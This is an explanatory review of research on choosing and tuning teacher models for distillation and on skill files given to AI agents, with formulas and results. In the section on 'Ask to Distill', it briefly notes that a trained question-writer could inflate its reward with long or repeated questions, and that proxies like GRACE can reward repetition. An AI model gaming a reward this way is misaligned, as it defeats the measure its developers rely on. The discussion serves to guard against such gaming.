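AgoraBench has one student, and its prompts and benchmarks are all in English. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) applies the same approach to Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. Its ten teachers range from a 0.4-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM to Cohere's 104-billion-parameter Command A. Each teacher wrote 10,500 examples per language, a third by inventing problems, a third by answering existing ones, and a third by translating English problems and answering them. The researchers repeated the whole process three times and fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on every batch.

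Llama 3.1 70B ranked ninth out of ten teachers. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 ranked first, the 12-billion version third and the 4-billion version fifth. In a regression that accounts for repeated measurements, neither a teacher's size (p = 0.51) nor its average score on multilingual benchmarks (p = 0.53) significantly predicted how good a teacher it was.

However, the regression predicts the Polyglot Score, a composite that Miranda and colleagues use to score teachers, rather than the student's gain. Half of the score is the student's average PGR on tests of cultural knowledge, chat and maths. The other half measures the data, for instance how varied the prompts are. A teacher can therefore earn a good score by writing data that rates well on these measures but does little for its student.

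The regression is also too imprecise to distinguish a useless predictor from a fairly good one, as was the case with AgoraBench. For benchmark scores, the estimated coefficient is 1.39 with a standard error of 2.20, so a 95% interval runs from about −2.9 to 5.7. The 180 data points come from only ten teachers, and running the same teacher three times adds little information about how another teacher would do.

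The published PGRs can be used to compare the teachers by their students alone. IBM's Granite 4.0, which has 3 billion parameters, produced the best students on average over the six languages, though it ranked only seventh on the composite. Llama 8B, last on the composite, produced better students than Llama 70B. Among the nine teachers whose size is public, the rank correlation between size and average student gain is just 0.07. So far, these results agree with the regression.

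But nearly all of the disagreement between size and gain comes from Arabic, where nine of the ten teachers, all except Granite 4.0, left their students worse off than the base model. Without Arabic, the rank correlation is 0.62, and the best students are those of Command A, the largest teacher. Dropping a language after seeing the results isn't a valid way to test a hypothesis, and 0.62 isn't significant with nine teachers. It does show that whether size appears to matter can depend on a single language. Czech provides almost no evidence either way, because every student's PGR there was between 0.51 and 0.55 (where 1 means recovering the whole gap).

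Comparing teachers from different companies may also hide an effect of size. In each of the three families with more than one teacher, larger models had higher composite scores. Gemma's scores rose with size from 0.47 to 0.60 to 0.73, and Llama's from −0.36 to 0.14, though the two Granite models scored almost the same. On student gain alone, the pattern held for Gemma and Granite but not for Llama. Size may well help among models built in the same way, and the regression may miss this because a small Gemma teaches better than a large Llama for reasons unrelated to size.

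Miranda and colleagues varied the student more than AgoraBench did. They used three other base models as students, in three of the languages, and the resulting rankings of teachers had correlations of 0.57 to 0.87 with one another. This supports ranking teachers once and reusing the ranking, although at 0.57 many teachers change places. For three of the four base models, a teacher from the student's own family was among the best two. Llama was the exception because it was a poor teacher in these languages for every student.

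They then tested the advice on Tagalog, which had played no part in the ranking. A student trained on data from GPT-4o mini, the teacher many developers would have chosen first, did about as well as one trained on existing public data. Aya Expanse, a teacher with a higher composite score, produced a better student. Switching to a Gemma teacher for the Gemma student helped further.

### Nine teachers who are all correct

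A weak teacher's data differs from a strong teacher's in at least two ways. It contains more mistakes, and it explains things differently. AgoraBench and *Polyglot Teachers* do not separate the effects of these differences. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, tried to remove the mistakes and see what effect the choice of teacher still had.

The researchers had nine models answer the training questions of three maths datasets, and kept only the questions that all nine got right. The teachers included a GPT-5 chat model, Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers fine-tuned separate students of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on each teacher's answers to those questions. They then compared each teacher's accuracy on the test with its students' accuracy.

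More accurate teachers did not consistently produce better students. Since every teacher had answered the same questions and every answer was correct, the differences between students must come from how the answers were written.

Suppose two teachers are asked for 15% of 80. One writes 0.15 × 80 = 12. The other takes 10% of 80, which is 8, halves it to get 5%, which is 4, and adds the two to get 12. Both are right, but a student that already tends to multiply by decimals has to change little to learn the first solution and much more to learn the second. Hu and colleagues show that different correct answers to one question can require very different changes to the student's weights, and they use this to choose answers that suit the student.

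Making both teachers use the same problems can remove a stronger teacher's advantage. In Kajitsuka and colleagues' bracket puzzle experiment, that advantage lay in the puzzles only the stronger teacher could solve, and it disappeared once both teachers had to use the same ones. By requiring nine correct answers, Hu and colleagues kept 6,739 of 7,473 questions from GSM8K, 4,951 of 7,500 from MATH, and 11,258 of 39,315 from DeepScaleR, the hardest of the three. This removed nearly three quarters of the hardest dataset, where a strong teacher would have had most to offer.

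The experiment is narrower than its title suggests. It compares only correct answers to questions that nine good models can all solve, and on those questions a higher-scoring model doesn't reliably write more useful answers. A developer with access to the strongest teacher would not normally discard the questions that the weakest one got wrong.

The teachers also differed little in competence on GSM8K. If all nine answered the same 90% of the training questions correctly, each scored at least 90% on the training set, so their scores were at most ten points apart.

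### Better pictures, worse lessons

The clearest decline comes from a study in which the teachers are image generators. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, including several versions of Stable Diffusion and the more recent FLUX and Qwen-Image. Each model made 500 pictures for each of 200 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier, on each model's 100,000 pictures and tested it on real photographs.

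When the prompt was just the category name, classifiers trained on pictures from newer image models tended to be worse at recognizing real images. This happened even though the newer models scored higher on standard tests of how well a picture matches its prompt.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues blame a loss of variety. If you ask a recent model for a picture of a goldfish five hundred times, every picture might be an attractive, well-lit side view. A classifier trained only on these pictures may not recognise a blurred goldfish at the edge of a murky pond in someone's holiday photo.

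The researchers measured this with two quantities, density and coverage. Density counts how many generated pictures fall close to real ones, in a space where similar pictures are near one another. Coverage is the share of real pictures that have at least one generated picture nearby. Five hundred copies of one realistic goldfish picture would have high density but low coverage. With detailed captions, the generated pictures had high density and low coverage, even though the captions improved the classifiers.

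Lack of variety was only part of the problem. The researchers also trained some classifiers on depth maps, which preserve an object's shape but not its surface, and others that could see only 9×9-pixel patches, which preserve texture but not overall shape. The gap between synthetic and real training data was much narrower for shape than for texture. Modern image models seem to draw a goldfish's outline correctly but make its scales less realistic.

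This study of image models is a looser test of the link between competence and teaching than AgoraBench is, because an image model's score for following prompts doesn't measure how well it classifies images, the task it is teaching. The lost accuracy also depended partly on the prompts. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe real photographs in two or three sentences and used the descriptions as prompts, they recovered some of the accuracy. The newer models could evidently draw more varied pictures than they did when given only a name. A developer without real photographs can't use this remedy.

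The mechanism carries over. A benchmark scores a teacher's outputs one by one, but a student learns from the whole collection, which can get worse even as each output improves.

### Tasks that defeat most teachers

In all these experiments, even the weaker teachers are reasonably good at the tasks. Some tasks are so hard that a weak teacher has nothing correct to pass on. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes one such task, and its approach to choosing teachers seems to follow much more closely the usual assumption that stronger models make better teachers.

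The task is to prove that a Rust program works, using a tool called Verus. Rust is a language popular for operating systems and storage software. A programmer writes down what must be true before a function runs and what must be true when it finishes, and Verus tries to verify that the function meets this specification. It often fails unless the programmer adds hints, known as proof annotations. There were few examples to learn from, since only eight verified systems were publicly available, with under 200,000 lines of code in total.

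*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) presents VeruSyn, a method for producing such examples in bulk with two very different teachers. One was Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers first fine-tuned on about 10,000 verified programs. It then wrote new programs with proofs, and the researchers fine-tuned it again on those that Verus verified. Experts wrote sample programs for Verus features missing from the data, and Llama produced thousands of variations on each. This process produced 6.9 million verified programs.

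That was enough for short programs but not for long ones with complicated dependencies. Earlier research had found that only recent and expensive models could prove real systems code, while cheaper or slightly older ones such as o4-mini and GPT-5 could not. The researchers therefore used a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded everything it did. They also tried GPT and Gemini models but found Sonnet's logs particularly informative. On 2,000 of the synthetic programs, with the proofs removed, the agent succeeded 871 times. It also made three attempts at each of 289 tasks from real systems, and 524 of those 867 attempts succeeded. These runs yielded 4,557 detailed examples of how to build or repair a proof.

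The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, proved 83% of the small problems in one benchmark, compared with 76% for Sonnet, and 49% of the problems from real systems, compared with 54% for Sonnet. It cost about 2% as much as Sonnet. These figures are for up to a hundred attempts per problem with five rounds of debugging, and they exclude the three systems that supplied training examples.

VeruSyn shows why a teacher's competence matters more as the task gets harder. Verus rejects every faulty proof, so a teacher contributes nothing on a problem it never solves. At Sonnet's success rate of about 60% on the real systems, a thousand good examples take around 1,650 attempts. A teacher that succeeded 2% of the time would need 50,000, and its successes would tend to be on the easiest problems, which the student needs least. VeruSyn is not a controlled comparison, though, because its two teachers did different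 work and the student learned from both. It also doesn't show that Sonnet explains proofs better than another model of equal skill would.

The checker also compensated for the weaker teacher's mistakes. Llama wrote the great majority of the training programs, and a faulty proof entered the training data only when paired with a repaired version that Verus had accepted. When a reliable check takes little compute, a mediocre teacher given enough attempts can produce many correct examples of moderate difficulty.

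### Why the results differ

The bracket puzzles and the Verus proofs both suggest that a stronger teacher helps by supplying more correct examples. If that is its main contribution, its advantage should shrink as the weaker teacher catches up, or as a filter makes the two sets of examples equally correct. Hu and colleagues made the sets equally correct, and the remaining difference was in style.

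The correctness of a teacher's answers can't fully explain how well its student does, though. AgoraBench did not remove wrong answers, which should have hurt the students of weak teachers most. A GPT-4o judge rated Llama 8B's coding solutions far below Claude's, yet Llama 8B's student did better than Claude's. The teacher's task may explain part of this. Answering set problems takes the same ability that the benchmark tests, and on that task the students ranked in the same order as their teachers. A teacher that invents problems also chooses what the student will practise, and a good choice can apparently make up for a fair number of bad solutions. The image models also had to invent, given only a category name, and they fell short in the variety of what they invented.

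Then there is the matter of which teachers the researchers compared. Suppose that over all language models, from hopeless to excellent, the correlation between a model's own score and its student's gain were r. If an experiment includes only teachers whose scores are bunched together, with k times the spread of the full population, the expected correlation drops to

r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

With r = 0.8 and k = 1/4, this comes to 0.2 / √0.4, or about 0.32. With nine teachers, a true correlation of 0.32 would be measured as negative roughly one time in five. A model that can't do algebra will teach it badly, but researchers rarely include such a model and developers rarely consider one. Developers choose among a handful of good models with similar scores, where the score is a poor guide even if the underlying relation is strong.

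The capacity gap, where it appears, mostly affects small students, and all the students in AgoraBench had 8 billion parameters. Miranda and colleagues repeated part of their study with a 32-billion-parameter student, and the three teachers ranked in the same order, with Gemma 27B ahead of Llama 70B. So a bigger student does not necessarily learn more from a bigger teacher. What the student already knows may matter as much as its size. The VeruSyn researchers thought that Sonnet's long proofs would not have helped much if the model knew little about Verus, which is one reason they also gave the student millions of simpler programs from Llama.

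## Predicting a student's result, and tuning the teacher to it

Training a student for every candidate teacher is the surest way to compare teachers, but it also takes the most compute. AgoraBench trained 54 students to compare six teachers. Researchers have therefore looked for proxies that they can calculate from a sample of a teacher's output, before any training, to predict how well its student will do.

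Some proxies describe only the data. Kim and colleagues measured properties such as response quality, problem difficulty and how predictable the text was, then combined these measures into weighted mixtures called components. They reported that five components explain 93.4% of the variance in PGR. This looks like a great improvement on the teachers' own test scores, which explained less than a tenth of it.

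The 93.4% figure describes six teachers and doesn't yet show that the same five components would predict the students of a seventh. A regression on five components has six adjustable numbers, counting the constant, so it can reproduce the average PGRs of six teachers exactly even if the components are meaningless. A close fit to all 54 results is harder to get by chance. But about 55% of the variation in those results lies between the nine settings, and a component that captures that variation doesn't help a developer choose a teacher for one particular job. A fairer test would fit the components to five teachers, predict the students of the sixth, and repeat this until each teacher has been left out once.

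The proxies that follow also take account of the student, which has to read the data.

### A reward discounted for unfamiliarity

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had various models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained small students on the answers. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters turned out to be a better teacher than the 27-billion version for almost every student. They compare the larger model's answers to a good university textbook in the hands of a primary school pupil. Their proxy, the compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR), marks a teacher down for this:

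CAR = r / (1 + β × L)

Here r is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, and L is the student's average loss on them before training. The constant β, which the researchers set to 3, controls how much the loss matters. Suppose one teacher's answers have an average reward of 12 and a loss of 1.0, while another's have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5. The first teacher's CAR is 12 / 4 = 3 and the second's is 10 / 2.5 = 4, so the second is the better choice for this student.

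The study covers 20 teachers and five students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The average rank correlation between CAR and the students' scores was 0.89. The reward model's score alone, without any adjustment for the student, reached 0.87, and most of the difference came from a single student. Two other reward models reached only 0.80 and 0.57. The choice of reward model therefore mattered far more than compatibility with the student, and a developer would have had no obvious way to know which one to use without first training the students.

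The students' scores also partly reflect the preferences of the GPT-4 models that judged their answers. In a side comparison, GPT-4 itself came last of seven teachers. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because its answers were shorter than those the judges score highly.

### How an answer would change the student

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, looked more directly at what training would do by calculating the student's gradient for each of a teacher's answers. The gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which training on that answer would push the student's weights, and how strongly. This requires neither an answer key nor access to the teacher's probabilities.

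Small gradients suggest that the student can learn the answers without changing much, and varied gradients suggest that the answers contain a lot to learn. Neither is enough by itself. When the untrained student served as its own teacher, its answers produced the most varied gradients because nonsensical answers also vary, but the student trained on them solved only 4% of the problems.

Their proxy, GRACE (gradient cross-validation evaluation), combines size and direction. The researchers split the answers into ten parts and set each part aside in turn. The other nine parts show which directions are common among this teacher's answers. Each gradient h in the part set aside then has a cost:

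cost(h) = Σⱼ (h · uⱼ)² / (λⱼ + ν/d)

The uⱼ are d directions at right angles to one another, and h · uⱼ is the gradient's component along each. The weight λⱼ is the share of the other nine parts' gradients, all scaled to the same length, that lies along uⱼ. The small ν/d prevents division by zero. GRACE is the formula's average value over all the answers, and lower is better.

Suppose 80% of the other gradients lie along one direction and 20% along a second. Ignoring the small term, a gradient of length 1 scores 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 in the first direction and 1 / 0.2 = 5 in the second, where lower is better. A teacher therefore does well when its answers produce small gradients in directions that are common among its other answers. Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that, for one step of an idealised kind of training, GRACE sets an upper limit on how strongly the result can depend on any single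 question. A student whose weights depend heavily on single questions is probably memorising them.

The tests covered fifteen teachers at eight temperatures each (temperature controls how random the teacher's wording is). For a Llama student with 1 billion parameters, the student's accuracy on GSM8K had a rank correlation of 0.86 with GRACE and 0.11 with the teacher's own accuracy. For an OLMo student of the same size, the correlation with GRACE was 0.74.

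A correlation covers all the teachers, including bad ones nobody would choose, so the researchers also measured how far the student of each chosen teacher fell below the best student. The most accurate teacher, Llama 70B, produced a Llama student 7.7 points below the best, while the teacher with the best GRACE score produced one only 0.3 points below. GRACE's advantage was much smaller on the harder MATH dataset with a 3-billion-parameter student, where choosing by accuracy left the student at least 5.9 points below the best and choosing by GRACE left it 3.9 points below.

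The 120 combinations of teacher and temperature are not 120 independent teachers, but they do show that GRACE can also help choose a teacher's temperature. For two Qwen teachers, the temperatures with the best GRACE scores were 0.9 and 0.5, close to the 0.8 and 0.4 that worked best.

Panigrahi and colleagues also describe how the measure could fail. If a teacher keeps repeating itself before answering, the repetitions are easy to predict and the gradients shrink. The teacher then gets an excellent GRACE score, though the student may learn almost nothing. They consider this rare among good teachers. In a preliminary test on science questions, some teachers with very poor GRACE scores still produced strong students.

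### Surprising but within reach

CAR and GRACE both favour answers that are easy for the student to absorb. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* starts from the objection that a student learns little from an answer it could almost have written itself. The researchers looked for text that the student would be unlikely to write but that is not too unfamiliar to it.

They used two measures of each token. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives the token. Rank is the token's place in the student's list of candidates, where 1 is the most probable. The rank-surprisal ratio of an answer is

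RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

with both sums running over all the tokens in the answer. Lower is better. Three single tokens show how it behaves:

| The token in the student's eyes | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it would have written anyway | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| Its second choice, a long way behind the first | 0.1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| Something it would hardly have considered | 0.0001 | 400, counted as 100 | 9.21 | 10.9 |

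The second token has by far the best ratio. The formula divides one sum by another instead of averaging the tokens' ratios, because a token the student is almost certain of has a surprisal near zero. A few such tokens would raise the average into the millions.

The researchers had eleven teachers solve 5,000 maths problems three times each and trained five base models on their answers. The rank correlation between the ratio and the students' scores averaged 0.86. The correlation was 0.23 for the teacher's own score, 0.01 for its size and 0.59 for GRACE. With 200 answers from each teacher instead of 5,000, the ratio's correlation was still 0.86, so it takes little compute to calculate.

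With only eleven teachers, a correlation of 0.86 for any one student has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.96. The result also depends on the limit of 100 on ranks. The average correlation was 0.82 with a limit of 500, but dropped to 0.70 with a limit of 50 or no limit. The researchers call the measure robust to reasonable changes, but they could see that 100 was a good value because they had already trained the students, and someone with new teachers and a new student couldn't check this before training.

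They also tested the ratio as a way for a developer to choose a teacher. For each student, they used it on 200 answers per teacher to pick the top two of six teachers. The students of the chosen teachers averaged 48.3, compared with 48.7 for a perfect choice, 45.7 for choosing by size and 45.6 for choosing by GRACE.

However, the ratio ranked Qwen3-30B-Thinking first for all five students, and that teacher also had the highest maths score of the six. Choosing the teacher by maths score would have produced the same five students, so the first choices give no reason to prefer the ratio to verified competence. The ratio improved on competence only in the second choice. Students of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had the second-highest maths score, did 2 to 6 points worse than students of the teachers that the ratio ranked second.

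The ratio seems to work better for choosing answers than for choosing teachers. For each problem, the researchers took the answer with the lowest ratio from a pool of 33, three from each teacher. This worked better than using any single teacher throughout for four of the five students, and fell half a point short of the best single teacher for the fifth.

### Choosing the answer that costs the student least

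Hu and colleagues also choose between answers, but their method, student-centric answer sampling (SCAS), favours the correct answer that requires the smallest change to the student. They proposed it after comparing nine teachers whose answers were all correct.

The squared size of a gradient is a sum over pairs of tokens. A pair adds a lot when the student represents the two tokens similarly and its errors on them are similar too, because both then push the weights in the same direction. Pairs within the question contribute almost the same amount whichever answer follows, so SCAS ignores them. Calculating the remaining pairs exactly for every answer would be slow, so Hu and colleagues approximate them:

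cost = (1 − λ) × d_A² × ‖μ_A‖² + λ × d_A × d_Q × (μ_A · μ_Q)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d_A, d_Q | The student's average loss on the tokens of the answer and of the question |
| μ_A, μ_Q | The average of the student's internal representations of those tokens, each scaled to length 1 |
| λ | A number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two terms |

The first term stands for pairs within the answer, and the second for pairs that link the answer to the question. If the student's loss is 0.4 on one answer and 0.8 on another, and all else is equal, the first term is four times as large for the answer with the higher loss. The student only has to read each answer once, and the result agrees fairly well with the exact gradients, with an average rank correlation of 0.78 for a 3-billion-parameter student and 0.84 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

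SCAS picks at random from the fifth of answers with the lowest estimated cost, because always taking the lowest would make the choice too sensitive to small errors in the estimate. After each of three rounds of training, the researchers recalculate the costs for the updated student.

They tested SCAS on six students with correct maths answers from 30 teachers. (The remaining training data, for following instructions, came from a single teacher, so it says nothing about choosing between teachers.) They ran rival methods with the same students, amount of data and training settings. These are the average scores of three Qwen2.5 students over six tests:

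| Method | 0.5B student | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAS | 24.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 |
| GRACE | 21.0 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 18.1 | 40.4 | 46.9 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the student finds the text) | 12.1 | 28.4 | 31.5 |

GRACE was usually the strongest competing method, and the rank-surprisal ratio was well behind it. The study that introduced the ratio ranked the two in the opposite order. Hu and colleagues also used the ratio to pick individual answers, which it had previously done very well, but it did even worse there than in the table.

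Hu and colleagues had no stake in whether GRACE or the ratio did better, so their comparison of the two is more independent than either study's own. But they did have a stake in SCAS and ran the whole comparison themselves, so they probably spent more time getting SCAS to work than they spent on its rivals. The same concern applies to the earlier studies, and in all of them the researchers' own measure came first.

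The disagreement is unlikely to be just noise, because the measures give high scores to different kinds of answer. On the four maths datasets, the ratio ranked the answers in nearly the opposite order to the gradient, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.86. If the student gives an answer low probability, that raises the answer's score under the ratio, provided its tokens rank high, and lowers it under SCAS. Which measure is right may depend on the circumstances. The students in the ratio's study were base models learning from long reasoning, while Hu and colleagues used students that could already follow instructions, and a more varied set of teachers. Nobody can yet choose between the measures from first principles, and the evidence for each comes mostly from maths.

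The table also leaves out the students' scores before training, as did the comparisons that Kajitsuka and colleagues re-examined. After training on answers selected by perplexity, the 7-billion-parameter student solved 21% of the GSM8K problems, less than half the smallest student's score with SCAS. A score that low suggests that some methods made the student worse, so part of SCAS's lead over them may come from doing less harm.

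### Training the teacher on what helps the student

All these measures help to choose among existing teachers or answers. If none of the options suits the student, even the best one will be a poor choice. The alternative is to change the teacher so that its output suits the student better.

Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, did this with measured effects instead of a formula about the text. Their teacher was Llama3-8B-Instruct, and it wrote instructions along with responses to them. The method has four steps:

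1. The teacher writes about 10,000 examples.
2. For each example, a copy of the student takes a single training step on it. The researchers record how much its loss on a fixed set of reference examples falls or rises.
3. They pair instructions that helped with instructions that hurt and train the teacher to prefer the first kind. They use direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other.
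4. The tuned teacher writes 10,000 new examples, and these train the student.

The instructions that helped were more specific than the ones that hurt. One that helped was to find the most efficient way to get a package across a city, given traffic, distance and cost. Those that hurt included explaining artificial intelligence in 100 words and translating a sentence about a hotel room into Spanish.

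The researchers compared each student with one whose teacher had not been tuned, so 50% means no improvement. After two rounds of tuning the teacher, the 8-billion-parameter student won 56.8% of these comparisons, corrected for length. A student trained on data from GPT-4o, a much stronger teacher, won 55.0%. For a 1.1-billion-parameter student, the two figures were nearly equal, at 54.5% and 54.0%.

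The evidence that a small tuned teacher can match GPT-4o is stronger than the evidence that it can do better. After one round, the larger student scored 54.9%, the same as GPT-4o's student. It took the lead only in the second round, which continued its training from the first. The tuned teacher's advantage was clearer on other tests. After the first round, its student solved 58.8% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 50.4% for GPT-4o's student. But the untuned teacher's student also solved 58.8%, so the advantage on this test did not come from the tuning.

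Measuring the effect on the student did help. When the researchers instead tuned the teacher on GPT-4o's opinion of each example, the student's win rate after one round was 53.4%, and when they used the student's loss on the example, it was 52.3%. Measuring the effect requires a training step for every example, and tuning for the 8-billion-parameter student added almost six seconds of processing per example.

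Li and colleagues also trained four larger students, of 7 to 9 billion parameters and from four different families, on data from the teacher they had tuned to the 1.1-billion-parameter student. All four did better than with data from the untuned teacher, so some of what the teacher learned must have been good for students in general. A developer can therefore tune a teacher on a small student and use it for large ones. The result also means that success with one student doesn't prove that a teacher has adapted to that student in particular.

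Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, tune the questions and leave the teacher alone. They work with on-policy distillation, so the questions need no reference answers. A separate copy of the student learns to write questions. For each one, the student attempts an answer, and every position t in that answer gets a score between 0 and 1:

sₜ = min(δₜ / δ_ref, 1) × ωₜ

The first factor measures how strongly the teacher and student disagree about the next token, up to a ceiling set by δ_ref. The second, ωₜ, is the probability the teacher gives to the student's leading candidates. If the teacher ranks the student's third choice above the student's first, both factors can be high. If the teacher strongly favors a token to which the student gives almost no probability, ωₜ is close to zero and the disagreement gets almost no weight. The rank-surprisal ratio is based on a similar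 idea, that the useful corrections are those close to what the student might already produce.

The question-writer could raise its reward by asking questions that lead to very long answers, or by repeating the same good question. Sun and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for questions that have long answers or resemble many others in the same batch.

The first student, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 25.7 on six maths tests before distillation, and its teacher averaged 48.4. The table shows the student's average after distillation with each set of questions.

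| Source of the questions | Student's average |
|---|---|
| A copy of the student, not tuned | 41.1 |
| A collection of real maths questions | 43.0 |
| Real questions filtered by how much teacher and student disagree | 44.1 |
| The tuned question-writer | 46.2 |

Three quarters of the improvement came without tuning. Tuning the questions added another five points and put them three points ahead of the real questions, though they were the best source on only four of the six tests.

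Sun and colleagues never train the student while they tune the question-writer, so its reward is a proxy, based on a prediction that certain disagreements will be useful. In Montessori-Instruct, by contrast, Li and colleagues observed one training step. This measures only short-term usefulness, since an example that helps at the first step may be redundant at the ten-thousandth.

A proxy's faults also matter more when a teacher is trained to score well on it than when it is only used to choose between existing teachers. GRACE, for example, has a fault that rewards repetition. This does little damage when choosing among a dozen ordinary teachers if none of them repeats itself, but training a teacher to get a good GRACE score would reward it for repeating itself.

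### What a proxy can replace

A proxy is good at narrowing the choice of teachers. In the test with six teachers, the two that the rank-surprisal ratio ranked highest included the best teacher for four of the five students. For the fifth, the better of the two fell 1.8 points short of the best. A developer could have trained each student with only those two teachers instead of all six and kept the better result, even if the proxy had ranked the two in the wrong order.

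The two students still have to be trained, then tested alongside the unmodified base model. All the measures in this section rank teachers or answers, and the top-ranked teacher or answer may still leave the student worse than before, as most teachers did in Arabic in the experiments by Miranda and colleagues.

A proxy also predicts only the score that researchers validated it against, which in most of these studies was accuracy in maths. It doesn't show whether a student that has improved at algebra has become worse at refusing dangerous requests. The problem is worse when researchers tune a teacher, because the student's results become part of the teacher's training. When Li and colleagues took the examples used to prompt the teacher from the test itself, the student's win rate after one round rose from 54.9% to 57.6%. Anyone who tunes a teacher to a student therefore needs a test that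 wasn't used in the tuning and, if others will use the teacher too, students that weren't used in it either.

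## Experiments with instructions handed to other agents

An agent that only reads instructions is easier to study than a student, because its weights stay the same. Researchers can run it on a task with and without the instructions, then give the same text to other models. But an agent may never open the file it needs, or may read it and then ignore it, whereas a student learns from its training data automatically.

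### Skill files that models write for themselves

*SkillsBench* tested whether a model that does well at a task can write notes that help a fresh copy of itself. Each of three leading agents attempted the same tasks with no skill files, with files that people had selected for that kind of work, and with files that it had written itself.

The self-written condition used two sessions. In the first, the agent read the task and explored the working environment, but was told to write reusable instructions instead of solving the task. Its only aid was Anthropic's official skill for writing skills. A new session of the same agent then attempted the task with only the finished files. Separating the sessions matters because an agent that writes notes and solves the task in the same session benefits from having thought about the problem, even if the notes are useless.

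| Agent | Pass rate with no files (%) | Change with selected files (points) | Change with its own files (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | +24.8 | −11.5 |

All three did worse with their own notes than with no notes. (An earlier version of *SkillsBench* gave different figures.) Each model wrote the notes it used, so a difference in ability between writer and recipient can't explain the result.

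The researchers read the logs and found three problems. Some solvers never discovered the files, some files were confidently wrong, and sometimes the writing session displaced work that the solver would have done. An unopened file can explain why the score didn't rise, but it can hardly lower it, so the loss must come mainly from the other two problems. Claude Code ran the writing and solving sessions in the same working environment, where leftovers from the writing could affect the solver. But it had the smallest loss of the three agents, so this can't account for the whole result. The other two agents wrote their files once per task and reused them in every attempt, so one bad file could spoil all three attempts.

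The gains from the selected files are probably higher than most developers would see. The organisers rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and they chose files that ranked in the top quarter by their own quality score. Those files averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skill files. Even so, average scores fell with the files on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases the researchers examined, the file prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better method the agent would have used by default, or pointed the agent to a solver it couldn't debug.

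Compact files raised scores by 19.0 points and standard-length files by 21.5, but the most comprehensive files raised them by only 0.7. The comprehensive files were for different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of this difference.

The benefit also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its files and tools. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from the selected files in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, but only 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source one. A developer who tests a file in one harness and deploys it in another may therefore see a different gain, even with the same model. A model's pass rate without the files was a poor predictor of its gain. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 41.1% of its attempts without the files and gained 7.1 points with them, while GLM 5.1 passed 32.7% and gained 25.7.

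### One file, different recipients

Lan and colleagues measured how much the effect of a skill file changes when a weaker model uses it. One of their files was Anthropic's public spreadsheet skill, which they gave to three OpenAI models. The table shows the percentage of 200 spreadsheet tasks each model completed.

| Recipient | No file | Original file | File adapted to this recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
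| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 67.5 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |

The original file raised GPT-5.4's score by 8.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by the same amount. A company that tested it on the larger model and deployed it on the smaller one would have made its product worse. The file didn't hurt every weaker model, since the weakest one gained from it. But across three benchmarks and two model families, the original files helped the strong agent in all five of its set-ups and hurt the weak agent in six of eight.

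Lan and colleagues attribute weak agents' failures to steps missing from the instruction file, which strong agents add on their own. In one log, GPT-4.1 mini had to rebuild a spreadsheet and preserve its formatting. It treated the job as verified once the formulas recalculated without an error, and never reopened the workbook to check the cells it had changed.

To measure such differences, they had a language model turn each agent's log into a list of steps. Each step has a general role, such as preparing, executing or validating, and a specific name. They then line the two lists up in the cheapest way that keeps both in order:

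distance = (cost of mismatched pairs + number of unmatched steps) / (m + n)

Here m and n are the lengths of the two lists. The penalty for a pair is 0 if both role and name agree, 0.5 if only the role agrees, 0.75 if only the name agrees, and 1 if neither does. Suppose the strong agent inspects, edits, checks and saves, while the weak one only edits and saves. The inspect and check steps are unmatched, so the distance is 2 / (4 + 2), or about 0.33.

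An agent can score lower even as its procedure moves closer to the strong agent's, which suggests that missing steps aren't the whole explanation. The original spreadsheet file halved GPT-5.4 mini's distance from GPT-5.4, from 0.227 to 0.111, but its score fell. On questions about long financial documents, the distance dropped from 0.275 to 0.168 and the score from 21.4% to 14.3%. The distance measure compares only step labels, so a careless check counts the same as a thorough one. GPT-5.4 mini may have replaced a simpler procedure it could carry out well with one it couldn't.

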